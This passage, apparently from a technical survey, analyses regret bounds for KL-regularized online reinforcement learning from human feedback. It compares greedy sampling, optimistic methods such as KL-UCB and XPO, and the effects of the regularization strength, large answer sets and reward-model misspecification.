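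Zhao and colleagues assume a subroutine that computes the Gibbs policy, and the learner must also compute the bonuses. For a neural network, computing a bonus means searching for two settings of the weights whose predictions agree on past data but differ on a new answer.

### Greedy sampling from comparisons

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that logarithmic regret does not require the bonus. Their learner fits a model to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood, draws one answer from the policy optimal for this model, and draws the other from the reference policy. A person then says which is better. They state a regret of order $e^\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)$, focusing on the dependence on $T$. Wang and colleagues trace the proof in more detail and find $\eta e^{2\eta}$ in place of $e^\eta$ for the Bradley-Terry model.

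The result also covers general preferences, which may be cyclic. Two players then each choose a policy, and each wants its answers to win but pays the KL penalty for leaving the reference. In the unique equilibrium both use the same policy, which satisfies

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta P(a,\pi)},$$

where $P(a,\pi)$ is the probability that answer a beats an answer drawn from π. This is a Gibbs policy whose reward is the chance of winning against the policy itself.

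In the earlier cycle, two thirds of users prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to funny, and funny to brief. If the reference policy gives brief, detailed and funny answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η = 10, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.603, 0.174 and 0.223, respectively. Funny answers gain probability because most users prefer them to brief answers, which are the most common. Detailed answers lose probability because most users prefer brief answers to them. Regret is the gap between the equilibrium value and the value of the learner's policy against its best opponent, with both penalties included.

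Wu and colleagues also treat a fixed batch of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, learning a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the pairs cover the answers as well as the reference policy would, and N is a million, their theorem requires about 222,000 comparisons at η = 1 and ε = 0.01 (with δ = 0.01). Data from the reference policy is enough, without any exploration, because the optimal policy can't move far from the reference policy.

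In their simulations, with linear models, six actions and η = 1, the regret of greedy sampling grew at nearly the same rate as that of optimistic methods and ended slightly higher. They leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

These regret bounds count only the answer from the learned policy and omit the one from the reference policy. The reference policy's regret never shrinks. In the table of three answers, it is 0.0076 per round at η = 1 and 0.123 at η = 10. A user who reads both policies' answers would incur this regret in every round. Drawing both answers from the learned policy, as in the derivation above, avoids it under Bradley-Terry.

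### Removing the eluder dimension

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension from the bounds for greedy sampling. With reward feedback, their learner refits by least squares in every round and plays the Gibbs policy of the fit. The fit's squared error, added up over all policies played so far, is at most of order log(NT/δ). Every one of those policies is within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of π′, so the error under π′ is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average over the past rounds:

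$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[e^2]\;\lesssim\;\frac{e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The sum of 1/(t − 1) over all rounds is at most 1 + log T. Regret is therefore of order

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The Bradley-Terry bound for Wu and colleagues' algorithm has the same form. For general preferences the exponential factor is $e^{3\eta}$.

The constants in the proven bounds are large. For a million functions, a million rounds, η = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound for reward feedback is about 477,000, compared with 204 for the online oracle. But exponential weights must update the weights of all million functions every round, while the least-squares learner can use any method that finds the best fit.

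The averaging step also requires past contexts to resemble the current one. When the contexts of a million defectors arrive in order, least squares can again select, in every round, the defector that is about to be wrong. With two equally likely reference actions and η = 1, the greedy learner incurs regret of 0.26 per round, or about 258,000 in total. The total regret of exponential weights stays below 204 on the same sequence.

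### What η = 10 does to greedy sampling

The exponential factor grows so fast that the greedy guarantee holds only for a narrow range of η. The table assumes a million functions and a million rounds. The KL-UCB row also assumes an eluder dimension of 20 and δ = 0.01, and ignores constants.

| | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{2\eta}$ | 7.4 | 485 million |
| Greedy, online oracle | 204 | 134 billion |
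| KL-UCB | 640 | 6,400 |
| Eluder dimension above which the least-squares greedy bound beats KL-UCB's | 102 | 6.7 billion |

The greedy bound for the online oracle exceeds one million, an average of one per round, once η passes about 4.5. KL-UCB's bound grows only in proportion to η, and Wang and colleagues show that it never exceeds order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms. With d = 20, that limit is smaller than the bound proportional to η once η passes about 220.

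To illustrate the factor's effect, suppose an answer has reference probability 0.001 and true reward 1, while all other answers have reward 1/2. The reward model wrongly gives the rare answer a score of 0, and a single trial would correct it. With η = 1, the greedy learner tries the answer about once in 1,650 rounds. The optimal policy would also use it rarely, so the total regret before the correction is below 1 on average. With η = 10, the optimal policy gives this answer 13% of the time, but the greedy learner tries it only about once in 148,000 rounds and accumulates regret of about 2,000 before the first trial. A learner with an uncertainty bonus would raise the rare answer's score and try it much sooner.

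Wang and colleagues ran a small simulation with three contexts, three actions, five candidate reward functions and reward feedback. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB for small and moderate η, but KL-UCB did better for large η. The simulation confirms the direction of the trade-off, but it is too small to show at what η KL-UCB would start to do better for a language model.

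### Zero regret with a mediocre answer

All these bounds measure regret on the penalized objective. In the table of three answers, the optimal policy at η = 1 has an expected reward of 0.586, while the best answer has a reward of 0.9. A learner that matches this policy exactly has zero regret, but its expected reward per round is 0.314 lower than if it always chose the best answer.

We can convert the guarantee into one about reward alone. Always giving the best answer a* costs a penalty of $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^\star))/\eta$, and the optimal policy does at least as well on the penalized objective. If q is the smallest reference probability of a best answer in any context, the ordinary regret is therefore at most

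$$\frac{T\log(1/q)}{\eta}+\text{penalized regret}.$$

With ten equally likely answers, a million rounds and the greedy bound for the online oracle, the best η is about 3.4 and the total regret bound is about 760,000. SquareCB's Theorem 1 gives a bound of 125,000 for the same class. KL-UCB's bound for d = 20 is about 77,000 at η = 60, ignoring constants, which is the $\sqrt T$ rate. Logarithmic regret comes from competing with an easier target, and greedy sampling does not replace SquareCB when reward alone is the goal.

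Developers have reasons to prefer the easier target. Zhao and colleagues point to the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities during preference training, which regularization is meant to limit. If the penalty reflects a real loss of this kind, penalized regret is the right measure. If the penalty is meant only to guard against errors in the reward model, low penalized regret is weaker evidence that users get good answers.

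### A vast set of answers

A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, yet none of these bounds depend on the number of actions K. This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound for ordinary bandits. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over a million answers, the optimal policy at η = 1 gives the best answer with probability at most 2.7 in a million, so failing to find that answer adds almost nothing to the regret.

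The policy would need η of at least about 13.8 to give that answer most of the time, and $e^{2\eta}$ would then be about a trillion. A large action set therefore still causes difficulty, because η has to be large.

Sampling directly from the Gibbs policy is hard because $Z_r$ is a sum over all answers. A learner can avoid computing $Z_r$ by drawing an answer from the reference policy, keeping it with probability $e^{\eta(\hat r(a)-1)}$, and repeating until it keeps one. The kept answer is an exact draw from the Gibbs policy. This takes at most $e^\eta$ attempts on average, a bound of about 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10. In practice, developers instead train the language model to approximate the Gibbs policy, and the theorems don't account for the resulting error.

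### Errors in the reward model

Most of the guarantees assume that the class contains the true reward function. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, relax this in an analysis from June 2026. If some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and answer, an optimistic learner that adds ζ to its bonus has regret of order

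$$\eta\,\bigl[d\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\bigr].$$

For ζ = 0.01 and η = 1, the extra term is 100 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. Misspecification of the same size added 158,000 to SquareCB's bound with ten actions, though that bound is for the unpenalized objective. The error is squared here because, as before, the penalized objective is flat near its optimum.

The main theorem assumes that ζ is known. When it isn't, Hong and colleagues suggest running several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for ζ. A more serious limitation is that ζ is the reward model's largest error on any answer, however rare. If a reward model is exact on ordinary answers but wrong by 0.5 on one unusual kind, then ζ = 0.5 and the extra term becomes 250,000.

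Such errors are likely where the reference policy rarely goes, because few comparisons cover those answers. Strong regularization limits the damage if rewards are bounded. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and η = 1, an answer with reference probability 0.001 can't exceed probability 0.0027. Without a bound, a mistaken score of 20 gives an answer with reference probability of one in a million more than 99% of the policy's probability at η = 1, if all other scores are between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues note that regularization can fail in this way when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Clipping the scores helps with these extreme errors, but not with scores that are plausible but wrong.

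Learning online provides some further protection, because if the reward model overrates an answer, the policy gives it more often and people's judgments correct the score. This doesn't correct the scores of underrated answers, which is why some methods add exploration. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work, so their result doesn't cover a reward model trained on comparisons.

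### Exploration for online preference learning

Wang and colleagues also give optimistic methods for learning from comparisons, under both Bradley-Terry and general preferences. The regret of these methods is of order $\min\{\eta d,\sqrt{dT}\}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the eluder dimension for pairs of answers. Like KL-UCB, they need an uncertainty bonus for each possible answer.

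Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), published by Xie and colleagues in 2025, trains the policy directly and builds optimism into the training objective, so it needs no separate bonus. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, XPO's guarantee requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a policy within ε of the optimum, whereas KL-UCB's requires on the order of $\eta/\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.01 and η = 1, XPO's requirement is 100 times larger, ignoring other terms. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because XPO learns from preferences and KL-UCB from rewards.

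Another option is to keep the greedy policy for one answer and draw the other from a policy chosen for its coverage. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, analyse this for general preferences that depend on d known features of each answer. The exploration policy must produce answers that vary in every direction of the feature space, and a number C, at most 1/d, measures how well it does so. Regret is then of order

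$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{\eta\,d^4}{C}\bigl(\log\tfrac Td\bigr)^2,\;\frac{d^2}{\sqrt C}\sqrt T\,\log\tfrac Td\Bigr\},$$

with no exponential factor in η. The proof uses only the strong convexity of the penalty, so it also works for penalties other than KL. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several language models, or at different levels of randomness, could provide the necessary variety.

The powers of d also make these bounds large. With 20 features, the best possible C, η = 1 and a million rounds, the two expressions are about 375 million and 19 million, ignoring constants, so both bounds are useless at that scale. At η = 10, they are still far smaller than a bound with a factor of $e^{3\eta}$ (about ten trillion) would be.
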